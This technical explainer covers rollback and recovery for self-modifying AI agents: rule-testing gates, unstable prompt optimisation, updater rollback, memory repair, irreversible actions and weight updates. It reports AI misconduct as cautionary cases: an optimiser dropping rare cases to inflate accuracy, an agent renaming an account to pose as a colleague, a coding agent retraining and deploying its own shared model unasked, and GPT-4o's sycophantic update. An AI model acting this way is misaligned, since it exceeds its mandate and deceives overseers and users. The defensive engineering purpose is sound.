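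A separate program scores the agent from 0 to 1 on measures such as task progress and correct use of tools. It raises an alarm if the agent's progress stalls or drops sharply, and saves the session if a second set of scores confirms the failure. The agent then reads the report and writes a new rule. The rule takes effect provisionally because the gate can measure it only while the agent is following it.

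The gate then replays up to three saved failures and two protected sessions. It keeps a rule only if the rule raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one or more of the failures and doesn't lower any score by 0.05 or more.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062, or 46%. Replays decided 803 of these cases:

| Result of the replays | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
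| Improved the target and harmed nothing measured | 420 | Keep |
| Improved the target but harmed something that had worked | 211 | Reject |
| Did not improve the target | 172 | Reject |

One in three of the 631 rules that improved their target did measurable harm elsewhere. The true share could be higher, because two protected sessions can't reveal much of the damage a rule might do.

A score could also be lower because of noise. With four scores in each of five sessions, the gate makes 20 comparisons. If chance produced a drop of 0.05 in 5% of them, and the scores varied independently, the gate would reject 64% of harmless rules. It kept 52% of the rules it tested by replay, so false alarms can't have been that common. But Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to see how often the verdict changed.

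The scoring program also made mistakes. During development, it gave agents poor scores for using the tools that let them read their own failure reports. It faulted this harmless activity in 14% of a sample of its explanations, and new instructions reduced the figure to 0.17%. In the airline customer-service tasks, an error in the replay limit ended many replays before the agent reached the behaviour in question.

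The gate has a weaker test for tasks it can't replay. It lets the agent follow the rule for three more sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent by at least five percentage points. With no earlier record, it uses a prior failure rate of 100%, so one session without the failure is enough. If the true rate is 50%, a useless rule passes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This test also has no protected sessions and can't detect harm elsewhere. It was the only test available for the command-line tasks, and the gate rejected no rules there.

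Agents with the gate had a higher average score in all 16 pairs, but most of the gains were small and only two were statistically clear. In the larger of those two comparisons, covering 166 app tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. These results are evidence for the whole system rather than for the gate itself, because no agent was allowed to keep its rules without testing them first. The system also cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

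The gradual decline mentioned earlier appeared in one of the five pairs with detailed records. As the agent's rules grew from 13 to 70, its advantage over the unmodified agent fell from +0.017 to −0.016. The system's second check replays saved failures with all the current rules in force and looks for a drop of 0.05 in a single saved session, so it could easily miss a smaller loss spread over many new tasks. A comparison with a fixed baseline on a large set of tasks would be more likely to detect it.

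The design also relies on the agent's cooperation. The agent has no tools for editing the scores, the gate or the saved sessions, but it could still store its behaviour somewhere else or write a rule whose harm the scores don't measure.

### When repeated improvement makes a system worse

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system keeps rewriting its own instructions. The team, at Massachusetts General Hospital, used 400 clinical notes that clinicians had labelled for three symptoms. They gave half to Pythia, an open-source program that improves prompts, and kept the other half for validation.

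Pythia started with a prompt containing only a symptom's name. A model classified each note by whether the symptom was present. The same model then explained the errors and wrote a new prompt, which was broader if the old one had missed too many cases and narrower if it had raised too many false alarms. Cagan and colleagues ran seven rounds for each symptom with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model.

They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real cases the system finds with how many of its positive answers are correct. The figures below come from the validation notes:

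| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, seventh round | Best F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

All three ended worse than they began. For brain fog, the share of real cases the system found swung between 100% and zero, as each correction went too far. Pythia's design includes a rule to go back one step when F1 falls below the previous round's score, but that didn't stop the swings.

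In its worst rounds, the system found no cases of brain fog and was still at least 95% accurate. Only about six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog, so a program that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate. An agent's health check can miss a failure in the same way. If 3% of an agent's work is spotting fraudulent invoices, it can stop doing this completely and lose only three percentage points on its overall success rate. Operators should therefore score rare but important tasks separately, and include enough of them to measure how well the agent does them.

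*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in a set of logic puzzles. The correct answer was occasionally "unknown", but an automatic optimiser produced a prompt that told the model never to give that answer. This incorrect instruction raised the score because the other answers were more common.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that checked the scores after each round and told Pythia to change direction if they hadn't improved. For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the notes Pythia was learning from and zero on the validation notes. The second was a selector that waited for all seven rounds to finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 on the learning notes. It picked the first round's prompt for every symptom, which avoided the later collapse but meant that the other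 six rounds contributed nothing. It also missed the brain fog prompt that scored 0.44.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2026) recommends letting the optimization run and then picking the best result, without trying to steer it. The evidence is thin, because the large difference between the guiding agent and the selector comes from about six notes on brain fog. The guiding agent did as well as the selector on shortness of breath (0.75) and somewhat worse on chest pain (0.64 against 0.72). The safer conclusion is that an operator should keep every version, since the best one may be several edits back.

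The top score among many versions is partly luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and an operator tests each on 20 tasks. There is a 90% chance that at least one scores 90% or more. The operator would then record an improvement where there was none, and the inflated score would make later versions look worse by comparison.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that added maths advice to a prompt for solving competition problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 60% to 66.7%, but on separate validation problems the new prompt scored 50.2%, slightly below the original's 51.1%. Validation scores can also mislead once an agent has used them to choose between prompts. In one run, the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3% on a final test of 150 questions, while a prompt that had skipped validation got 52.0%. That gap is only four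 questions, too few to show that the second prompt was better, but the result didn't support ranking the first one highest.

An operator should therefore retest the winning version on tasks that weren't used to choose it, and record that second score with the baseline. These tasks become a less reliable test each time the operator uses them to choose between versions. If the agent is in regular use, the operator can add new tasks from its recent jobs once someone has checked the results.

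## Memory, databases and outside effects that a rollback leaves changed

Restoring an agent's old code doesn't restore the data the code works on. Suppose a new version of a harness runs for an hour before its supervisor rejects it. In that hour, the new version converts the agent's memory database to a new format, saves a wrong office address for its owner, reorganises a project folder and emails two customers. The supervisor then restores the old code exactly. The old code may be unable to open the converted database. The wrong address is still in memory, the folder is still rearranged, and the customers have read their emails.

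It helps to separate four layers, because each needs a different remedy:

| Layer | Examples | What can restore it | The catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Harness code, libraries, prompts, settings | A saved copy of the old version | Intended changes to settings disappear too |
| Stored data and memory | Databases, notes, summaries, skills | A backup from before the update, or repair of single records | A backup loses what the agent has learned since; a repair can miss records |
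| Working environment | Project files, running processes, accounts on shared services | Version history, a disk snapshot, stopping old processes | Other people's later work may disappear |
| Effects in the world | Sent messages, payments, approvals | Nothing; a refund or a correction can offset some of them | The offset costs something and may come too late |

Slots and archives deal with the first layer, but there are far fewer mechanisms for the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offer any rollback mechanism.

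*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action already has permission to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three, but a public post fails the third even if the agent deletes it a minute later.

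Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call, and rated 333 as leaving nothing to undo. Of the other 203, they rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the least reversible class. A reviewer checked 148 of these draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The reviewer agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft did, so the share of reversible tools may be smaller.

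### Databases that the old code can't read

A schema migration converts stored data to a new format, which older software may be unable to read. For example, an update might split each contact's "name" field into a first name and a surname. After a rollback, the old code looks for "name" and finds nothing. If it then saves new contacts in its own format, the database ends up with a mixture that neither version handles properly. Data and message incompatibilities between versions were the most common cause in the 2021 study of upgrade failures described earlier.

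OpenClaw keeps its data in one shared SQLite database and another for each agent. Each database is a file that includes a number marking its format. OpenClaw won't open a database whose number is higher than the installed version supports, and its updater won't install a version that declares support only for formats older than those on disk. This stops old code from damaging new data, but it also means that users can't undo an update that changed the format just by reinstalling the old version. Lowering the number by hand doesn't help, because the data stays in the new format.

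OpenClaw's automatic rollback is built around this problem. Before switching versions, the updater keeps the old package, notes each database's format number and saves an exact copy of the configuration file. The new version's repair command, called Doctor, then converts any outdated settings and reports a hash of the file it wrote. If the new gateway fails its checks, the updater goes through these steps:

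1. It compares the format numbers with the ones it noted. A changed number or a missing database rules out a rollback. A newly created database is acceptable only if the old package can read it.
2. It compares the configuration file's hash with the one Doctor reported. If they differ, someone has edited the file since, and the updater won't overwrite it.
3. If both comparisons succeed, and the old package had passed verification before the update, it stops the new gateway and puts back the old package, its service definition and the saved configuration.
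4. It restarts the old gateway and checks its health, version, plugins and chat channels again.

If the last step succeeds, the updater records the run as rolled back. The update command still returns an error, so that a script doesn't treat the recovery as a successful update.

Two invented updates both start with databases at format 12 and leave the gateway unable to connect to WhatsApp. One of them only renames a setting, so the databases stay at format 12. The configuration file has changed, but its hash matches Doctor's, so the updater can identify the change as part of the update and reverse it. A few minutes later, the old gateway is running with the old setting name, and WhatsApp works.

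The other update also splits a table of conversations in two, which raises the format number to 13. The old package supports formats only up to 12, so the updater does not roll back and reports `state-migrated-no-rollback`. The new version stays installed, and if its gateway still responds, it can keep serving the other channels while OpenClaw's repair agent or a person tries to fix it. To get the old version back, the owner has to restore a backup from before the update.

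An ordinary edit can also block the rollback. If the owner notices that WhatsApp is down and changes a setting before the updater has finished its checks, the hashes no longer match. An edit by the agent would presumably have the same effect, since the hash doesn't depend on who made the change. An operator whose agent adjusts its own settings should therefore delay those edits until the new version has passed those checks.

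The format number also does not show whether the data is correct. If the rejected version saved the wrong office address in format 12, both comparisons succeed, the rollback goes ahead, and the restored gateway passes every check with the wrong address still in memory.

Developers can often avoid a blocked rollback by splitting the update into two releases. The first can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one. Once it has proved reliable, the second starts writing the new format. At each step, the previous version can still read everything on disk. A supervisor could apply the same rule to an agent's own edits by letting them add fields to stored data but not rename or remove any until the operator has approved a new baseline.

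### What a full recovery point contains

OpenClaw's updater copies the configuration file automatically, but it doesn't make a full backup. The owner has to request one before the update. According to OpenClaw, a complete recovery point includes all of the following, saved together:

- the matching version of OpenClaw, either as a package or as source code with its built program files
- the configuration file, including its record of which version last wrote it
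- the shared database and every agent's own database, including any stored in unusual places
- the agents' working folders and login credentials, and any original files that earlier migrations kept

The standard backup archive doesn't contain the OpenClaw package, so the owner has to reinstall the right version separately. The archive also leaves out files that change constantly, such as logs and queues of messages waiting for delivery. For an exact copy, the owner has to stop the gateway and take a snapshot of the whole disk or virtual machine.

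SQLite can keep recent changes in a second file, called the write-ahead log, before moving them into the main database file. Copying only the main file while the database is in use can therefore lose changes that the program had already saved. OpenClaw's backup command avoids this by having SQLite make a consistent copy.

Restoring a backup discards everything saved since it was made. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to save a separate copy of the current state first, and to keep the gateway stopped while they restore. They should also switch off automatic updates, or the updater may install the faulty version again straight away.

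The agent's loss of recent memory can also cause problems. If an owner restores a midnight backup at 5 p.m., the agent forgets 17 hours of conversations. A customer it promised to call at 6 p.m. will still expect the call. It would be sensible to give the restored agent a list of the messages it sent during those hours, taken from the chat services' records.

### Removing one edit and keeping the later ones

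Restoring a backup returns everything to a single moment, but an operator may want to remove one harmful edit and keep the useful ones that followed. Sah and colleagues built EvoUndo to test whether an agent's edits to its harness can be undone individually.

Call the harness's state before an edit s, and its state afterwards m(s). Before making the edit, the system records whatever the edit will overwrite, written w(s). An undo program u then takes the edited state and the record, and has to produce a state equivalent to the original:

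u(m(s), w(s)) ≃ s.

Equivalent here means that the settings, tools, files and so on match in content, though timestamps and memory addresses may differ. EvoUndo determines what the edit changed without relying on the model's own list. Anything outside the parts the undo program declares must match exactly. An edit that opens a network connection also returns a receipt for it, because nobody can record a connection before it exists.

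An undo program that works from one starting state may fail from another. Suppose an edit adds a tool called "search", and the undo program deletes it. That is correct if the agent had no such tool before, but if it did, the edit replaced the old tool, and deleting the new one leaves the agent with none. EvoUndo therefore records the state, applies the edit, undoes it and compares the result with the original, from many starting states. An undo program has to succeed in all ten of the states that the model gets feedback on. It also has to succeed in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets, one of which contains structures unlike those in the first ten.

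Of the 600 generated edits mentioned earlier, 197 improved the harness but failed this test. Sah and colleagues found that ordinary repair, in which the model is shown what failed and gets up to four attempts to fix the undo program, fixed none of them.

For 48 of them, the model had sufficient undo operations but lacked information, because the feedback named only the part of the harness that was wrong. When the feedback listed the exact entries that differed, the model fixed 38 of the 48.

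Another 143 needed operations that the model didn't have. The basic set could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but it couldn't put an item back in its place in an ordered list, restore a file or remove an event listener (code that runs when an event occurs). Better feedback fixed none of these, but with a richer set of operations the model fixed 142. Even the reference program, which reverses an edit's steps from last to first using information the model doesn't get, failed on the remaining six edits. Sah and colleagues attribute these six failures to shortcuts in the program's code.

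| Edits fixed, out of 197 | Basic operations | Richer operations |
|---|---|---|
| General feedback | 0 | 180 |
| Exact feedback | 38 | 167 |

With the richer operations, exact feedback made the results slightly worse. This didn't happen with a second model, so it may not mean much. The richer operations improved the results with both models.

All of this took place in a simulated harness held in memory, with no outside services. And when Sah and colleagues compared EvoUndo with plain copying, copying won. They took 300 new tasks, made a second, legitimate edit after the first, and then tried to remove only the first:

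| Method | Succeeded when the later edit was elsewhere | Succeeded when the later edit was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the entire old state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run EvoUndo's undo program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the entire state always failed because it erased the later edit. If the harness can save the old values of whatever an edit changes, it should do that rather than ask a model to write an undo program. However, restoring saved values worked only about half the time when the two edits changed the same part, such as the same ordered list. In those cases it is safer to remove the later edits, from newest to oldest, and then reapply the ones worth keeping.

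In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a document erased what a colleague had written since the copy was made. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, kept the colleague's text if it was in a separate paragraph from the agent's edits, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In another test, someone added a row to a database table that the agent had created. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would have passed, because the two matched exactly.

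### Corrupted memory and what the agent built on it

*Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an autonomous agent, describes a memory failure that no code rollback could have fixed. The agent kept a file of scored ideas that helped it decide what to work on. In April 2026, one of its sessions tried to add a test result to the file but replaced all of its contents with that single line, deleting 248 others. Nothing crashed, and the change passed the automatic checks.

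Three other functions then got worse without any error message. The news digest no longer recognised ideas the agent had already considered, the agent had no list to fall back on when its tasks were blocked, and later sessions started without their usual summary of priorities. The agent noticed hours later, when the digest reported 20 new items and none already tracked. It recovered the old file from Git history and merged in the new test result, which took about ten minutes.

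The harness had worked as designed, so restoring last week's code would not have helped. The post suggests rejecting any change that removes more than half of such a file, similar to OpenClaw's limit on configuration edits by its own tools. That check would have caught this fault, but it would miss an edit that gets a single line wrong.

An error in an agent's memory can spread to other saved data. Suppose an agent notes on Monday that its owner's office is at 12 Mill Road, when the correct number is 21. By Friday the agent has copied the address into a profile summary, written a skill for booking couriers that includes it, and saved a price quote based on it. If the owner then deletes Monday's note, the skill will still send couriers to the wrong building.

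Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting a source, or by changing a tool that stored procedures relied on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, so that the agent can't act on it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and tests each new item. An item returns to use only if it and the repaired items it depends on pass.

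With a complete record of which items came from which, this method left no outdated item in use. But it put only 5% to 45% of the repair candidates back into use, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change, so the agent also lost a lot of useful memory. That loss is acceptable when the bad source is a courier address, but less so when it is a minor preference that hundreds of other notes mention.

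*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that tries to keep more of an agent's memories and plans. The method follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, plans and later memories that used it, but keeps any that also cite an unaffected source. It then reruns only the steps that matter for the agent's final answer. After the repair, the agent answered correctly in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases where the faulty memory was already known.

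They then asked the same question again in a fresh session that used the repaired memory, and 26.6% of the corrected cases went wrong again. Rerunning nearly every step reduced this to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case, up from 5.7. These tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the rates are probably different today. The method is also lenient because it keeps a claim that has one unaffected source, even if that source supports only half of the claim. Operators should test any memory repair by asking the same question again in a new session.

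All such repairs depend on records that the agent made beforehand. The similar repair proposed in *MemTX* (2026) can't reach a derived item if nobody recorded where it came from. Chen and colleagues list the places an operator may have to search: summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, files shared with other agents, and anything already sent outside. They recommend isolating suspect items before deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence of where else the error spread. An operator can claim recovery only for the items found and tested. Chen and colleagues also found little research testing whether repairs reach derived items.

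A harness can make this search much easier by storing, with every memory, summary and skill, the sources it came from and the version of the harness that wrote it. After a rollback, the supervisor can set aside everything that the rejected version wrote. Without these labels, the operator has to treat everything written since the fault as suspect, which includes all the derived items still in the agent's own memory but also much sound memory. A history that the agent can add to but not rewrite, like the one in Exo, at least preserves the order of events.

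### Actions that a restored agent repeats

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four types. Some, such as reading a web page, change nothing. Some, such as renaming a private file, can be reversed exactly. Others, such as charging a customer's card, can only be compensated for, at some cost. The rest, such as telling a stranger a secret, can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Once the agent has charged the card, a better model or prompt can't make the refund free. Developers can lower that cost only by changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or delaying the charge.

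Some outside effects are easy to reverse, but only if someone knows about them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question over chat. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's own memory and files would leave the account with the wrong name. A log of changes to outside systems would let an administrator correct the name in seconds.

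In the same study, a language model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs from other agent systems. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. Nobody reran the agents to confirm these judgements, and they concern failed tasks, not failed updates. But they are a reason to change something before restarting from a checkpoint, if only by telling the agent what went wrong.

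Restoring an agent can cause new damage by erasing its knowledge of what it has already done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored a coding agent to a point just before it made a payment to a simulated bank. The agent paid again in all ten trials, but never paid twice in ten trials without a restore.

Payment services usually guard against duplicate payments with a reference number. If an ordinary program crashes and retries, it sends the same number, and the bank ignores the repeat. A restored agent writes the request again and may generate a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the ACRFence survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once. The proposed remedy, which its designers had not yet built, is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action. If the restored agent requests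 the same payment again, the program returns the old receipt and sends nothing. If the agent changes the recipient, the program blocks the payment until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

After a rollback, it isn't always obvious whether an action repeats an earlier one. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, chooses a supplier and authorises the payment. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at a second supplier, and merges that work into the current task. The restored files have no record of the approval or payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or order a second laptop.

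The proposed checker works from an execution record the agent can't change. The record must include the results the task still requires, the approvals and payments already authorised, which calls refer to the same action, and which rules apply to calls already in progress. The checker uses this record to list every way the task could still finish within the rules, then discards any that could leave a required result impossible to reach. If none are left, it rejects the restore or merge and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

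A complete log of calls isn't enough. If the system has lost the link between a restored call to "approve purchase" and the approval the school already gave, it can't tell from the call's wording whether it needs new permission. Merging branches can also fail even when each branch works on its own. Suppose a company requires approval before an ordinary software release, but allows an emergency release to go out first and be reported afterwards. A workflow that has to keep both options open for the same release has no safe first step, because releasing immediately rules out the ordinary route and waiting for approval rules out the emergency one.

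Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the checker and its rules in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through the checker and someone has described the task and its rules in advance. These conditions are realistic for purchasing or software releases. A personal assistant that gets a new kind of request every hour has no such description, so its operator must rely on a plain log of irreversible actions and a person's judgement.

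An operator can also prevent many of these problems by limiting what a new version may do during its trial. The new version might write emails while a separate program holds them until the version passes its health check. If the supervisor rolls back, it deletes the held emails, so no customer sees them. The delay is a nuisance in a live conversation, and the operator still has to test sending separately, for example by letting the new version email only the owner.

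## Updates to model weights

Retraining the model can change an agent's behaviour even if its harness stays the same. An operator who saved the old weights can easily restore them, but it is harder to notice that the new weights are worse. An operator who rents a model over the internet has no copy of the weights to restore.

### How a weight update differs from a code edit

A reviewer can read a code edit before anyone runs it. The edit MOSS made to OpenClaw, for example, added 177 lines, which a programmer could check in about an hour. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, produces nothing a person can read this way. If it adjusts every weight in a model with 70 billion weights, comparing the old and new files gives a list of 70 billion small numerical changes.

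Some AI models can now read weights to a limited extent. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes experiments by Takehi and colleagues with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Astra could tell from the raw numbers what small game-playing networks did. It also found a fault that made a small language model reason in circles, and fixed it by changing about 128,000 weights (0.016% of the total). Matthew Honnibal objects that the experiments don't separate what Astra can read unaided from what it can do by running code, and Sean Goedecke argues that Astra repaired the language model with the same steps a human researcher would take.

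The model that Astra repaired has 0.8 billion weights, and its makers had already warned about the loops. Finding a known fault in a small model is much easier than confirming that an update to a model 90 times larger has no faults, so operators can't yet approve a weight update by inspecting it.

The same repair shows that a small edit can affect skills it wasn't meant to change. Astra was trying to make the model better at maths, and the model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, but its score on a separate test of following instructions also tripled. An equally small edit could do as much harm to a skill that nobody thought to test. In a harness, changing the email tool usually doesn't affect the calendar tool because they are separate pieces of code, whereas a model uses many of the same weights for both jobs. The health check for a weight update therefore has to cover all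 of the agent's work, and each part needs the large number of test runs calculated earlier.

Reversing a weight update without a saved copy is unreliable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites an experiment on two methods for editing single facts in a model. Masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits but left the rest in place. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tests whether a model can repair a damaged copy of itself, and finds that this works only in larger models. Loading a saved copy restores every weight exactly and doesn't require a capable model.

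### Full checkpoints and adapters

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 140 GB, so storing both the old and new versions takes 280 GB. That much disk space is cheap, but running both versions at the same time is more expensive because both have to fit in GPU memory.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

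W + BA

in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 20 columns and A has 20 rows, they contain about 328,000 numbers between them, or 0.5% as many. An adapter with 0.5% of the weights of the 70-billion model takes up 0.7 GB.

| | Full checkpoints | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra version | 140 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Storage for two versions | 280 GB | 141.4 GB, including the original model |
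| Storage for 70 versions (ten a day for a week) | 9,800 GB | 189 GB, including the original model |
| Processor memory for the weights of two versions at once | 280 GB | 141.4 GB |

Adapters make it practical for an operator to keep the kind of archive that helped the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rollback is also quick, because the program that runs the model only has to swap one adapter for another. If every adapter turns out to be bad, the operator can still run the original model without one.

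An adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, so its record should include a hash of that model's file. Although an adapter is small, it needs the same tests as a full checkpoint, because adding BA to the model's weights W can change any answer.

The advantages disappear if the operator merges the adapter by computing W + BA once and saving the result as the new W. People do this to make the model slightly faster, or to build the next update on top of the last one. Subtracting BA later doesn't reliably restore the old weights, because the computer rounds each result. If it keeps three significant digits, a weight of 0.996 plus a change of 0.0062 is 1.0022, which it stores as 1.00. Subtracting 0.0062 then gives 0.9938, which it stores as 0.994 instead of 0.996. One such error is harmless, but the operator no longer has the exact version that passed the tests. As with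 Virtual A/B on phones, merging is safe only if the operator no longer needs the old version or has another copy.

### Forgetting after repeated self-training

A model that learns something new can lose something it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters most for an agent that keeps training itself.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a short passage and lists facts that follow from it. The system fine-tunes an adapter on the list, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it again. In an earlier training stage, the system rewards the model for lists that lead to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone,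 and 47.0% with SEAL.

Those figures are for one passage at a time. Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in sequence, updated it after each, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse completely.

SEAL's accuracy does collapse over longer sequences of updates. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) presents a successor and compares it with SEAL on 100 passages learned one after another. SEAL answered 13.7% of questions correctly immediately after each update, but only 1.3% after the full sequence. Adding a reward for not forgetting raised retention to 20.5% and improved the immediate score. If the questions were about as hard as those in the original SEAL tests, even 20.5% is below the 32.7% that a model scored there with no updates.

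SEAL did much better when it learned many passages together, answering 43.8% of the questions after a single training run on material from 200 passages. An agent's operator could therefore keep all the training material and periodically train a new adapter on all of it, starting from the original model, instead of stacking updates. If a source later proves wrong, the operator can leave it out of the next run. This takes more computing time, but the operator doesn't have to work out which of many updates did the damage.

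Another option is to test each adapter before merging it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built a gate for SEAL that asks the model about facts from earlier updates. If the new adapter lowers accuracy on those questions by more than 7%, the gate looks for the largest fraction α for which

W + αBA

stays within the limit. It rejects the adapter if even the smallest permitted fraction does too much harm. A supervisor can't do this with code, since applying 60% of an edit to a program would probably just break it.

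Hoy and Celik tried three versions of the gate, each in 12 runs of eight updates. One measured accuracy, another the model's confidence in its answers, and the third how far its word probabilities had moved. The model's outputs drifted by similar amounts under all three, but the gate that measured accuracy produced the largest total improvement. Each published result is the better of two evaluations, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Still, it makes sense to test whether the agent's answers are correct, since two models can drift equally far and differ in how much they get right.

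Limiting the loss from each update doesn't limit the total loss, since several updates that each lose 6% can pass in a row. Weight updates, like code edits, therefore also need to be compared with a fixed baseline.

A health check that always repeats the same questions could miss a large part of the damage from a weight update. *ForgetBench* (2026) compares methods for editing facts in a model's weights, with results ranging from rapid loss of old facts to no loss. The method that best retained old facts when asked the original questions did much worse when the questions were rephrased. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found a related effect in training, where varied examples of a new fact preserved substantially more of the model's earlier knowledge.

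Keeping the original file intact does not prevent forgetting either. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that limits changes to a model so tightly that the distributed file stays identical, bit for bit, which held for all 1.4 billion weights after each of four updates. But after the next three updates, the model retained only 31% of its recall of the first task. Each update also shrank the room left for learning to 82.5% of its previous size, so about 10% would remain after 12 updates (0.825¹²). An agent that updated itself ten times a day would reach that point early on the second day. The operator could still return to the original model, but would lose everything the agent had learned.

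### A coding agent that retrained its own model

Zweiger and colleagues set out to make a model train itself. In the experiment mentioned at the start, Irregular tested whether an agent would train itself when given an ordinary maintenance job.

The system ran two instances of one open-weights model, both loaded from the same checkpoint. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered the application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language called kelp. For example, when asked to add a column showing each row's rating minus 1.09, it was supposed to produce a one-line kelp command. It initially scored 0% on a set of test queries.

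Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent had access to the application's code, the testing and training tools, and the model weights, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the fault to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model, and deployed the result for both the application and future instances of itself.

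Fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model a language it has never seen, so it is an understandable choice here. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. This will probably become less of an obstacle as models improve.

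An operator shouldn't give an agent's account write access to the weights unless the agent's job includes training. If a simpler remedy exists, such as adding a description of kelp to the application's prompt, the operator can mention it in the task description. Deleting a paragraph from a prompt is much easier than working out what else a fine-tuned model has lost.

Irregular's further tests showed effects beyond kelp. A model retrained in this way could retain sensitive information from its training examples and lose a limit on its behaviour from earlier training. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Irregular concludes that operators should control whether an agent may change a model at all, as well as who tests and approves the result.

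If the application, the coding agent and the repairer share a model, one bad update can break all three. Suppose the fine-tuning goes too far and the model starts answering every request with the kind of text it was fine-tuned to produce. The application may still pass all its tests, but the next coding agent to start will load the same weights and write that text where the harness expects a shell command, so it can't fix the model or anything else. A second coding agent can't help either if it uses the same model.

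An agent that updates its own weights may not notice that the update has failed. If it keeps the old weights in memory until it restarts, it can finish the job, check the application and honestly report success. An operator should therefore start a new instance with the new weights and give it a maintenance task before the old instance shuts down.

Adapters can separate the roles of application and coding agent without a second large model. The application could use the shared model with a kelp adapter, while the coding agent uses the same model without it. The agent could then remove a bad adapter, which would break only the application. This doesn't help if the shared model's file is damaged, so the operator still needs a protected checkpoint, and preferably a different model for repairs.

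### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented withdrawal of a bad weight update involved ChatGPT, whose default model at the time was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
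- On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

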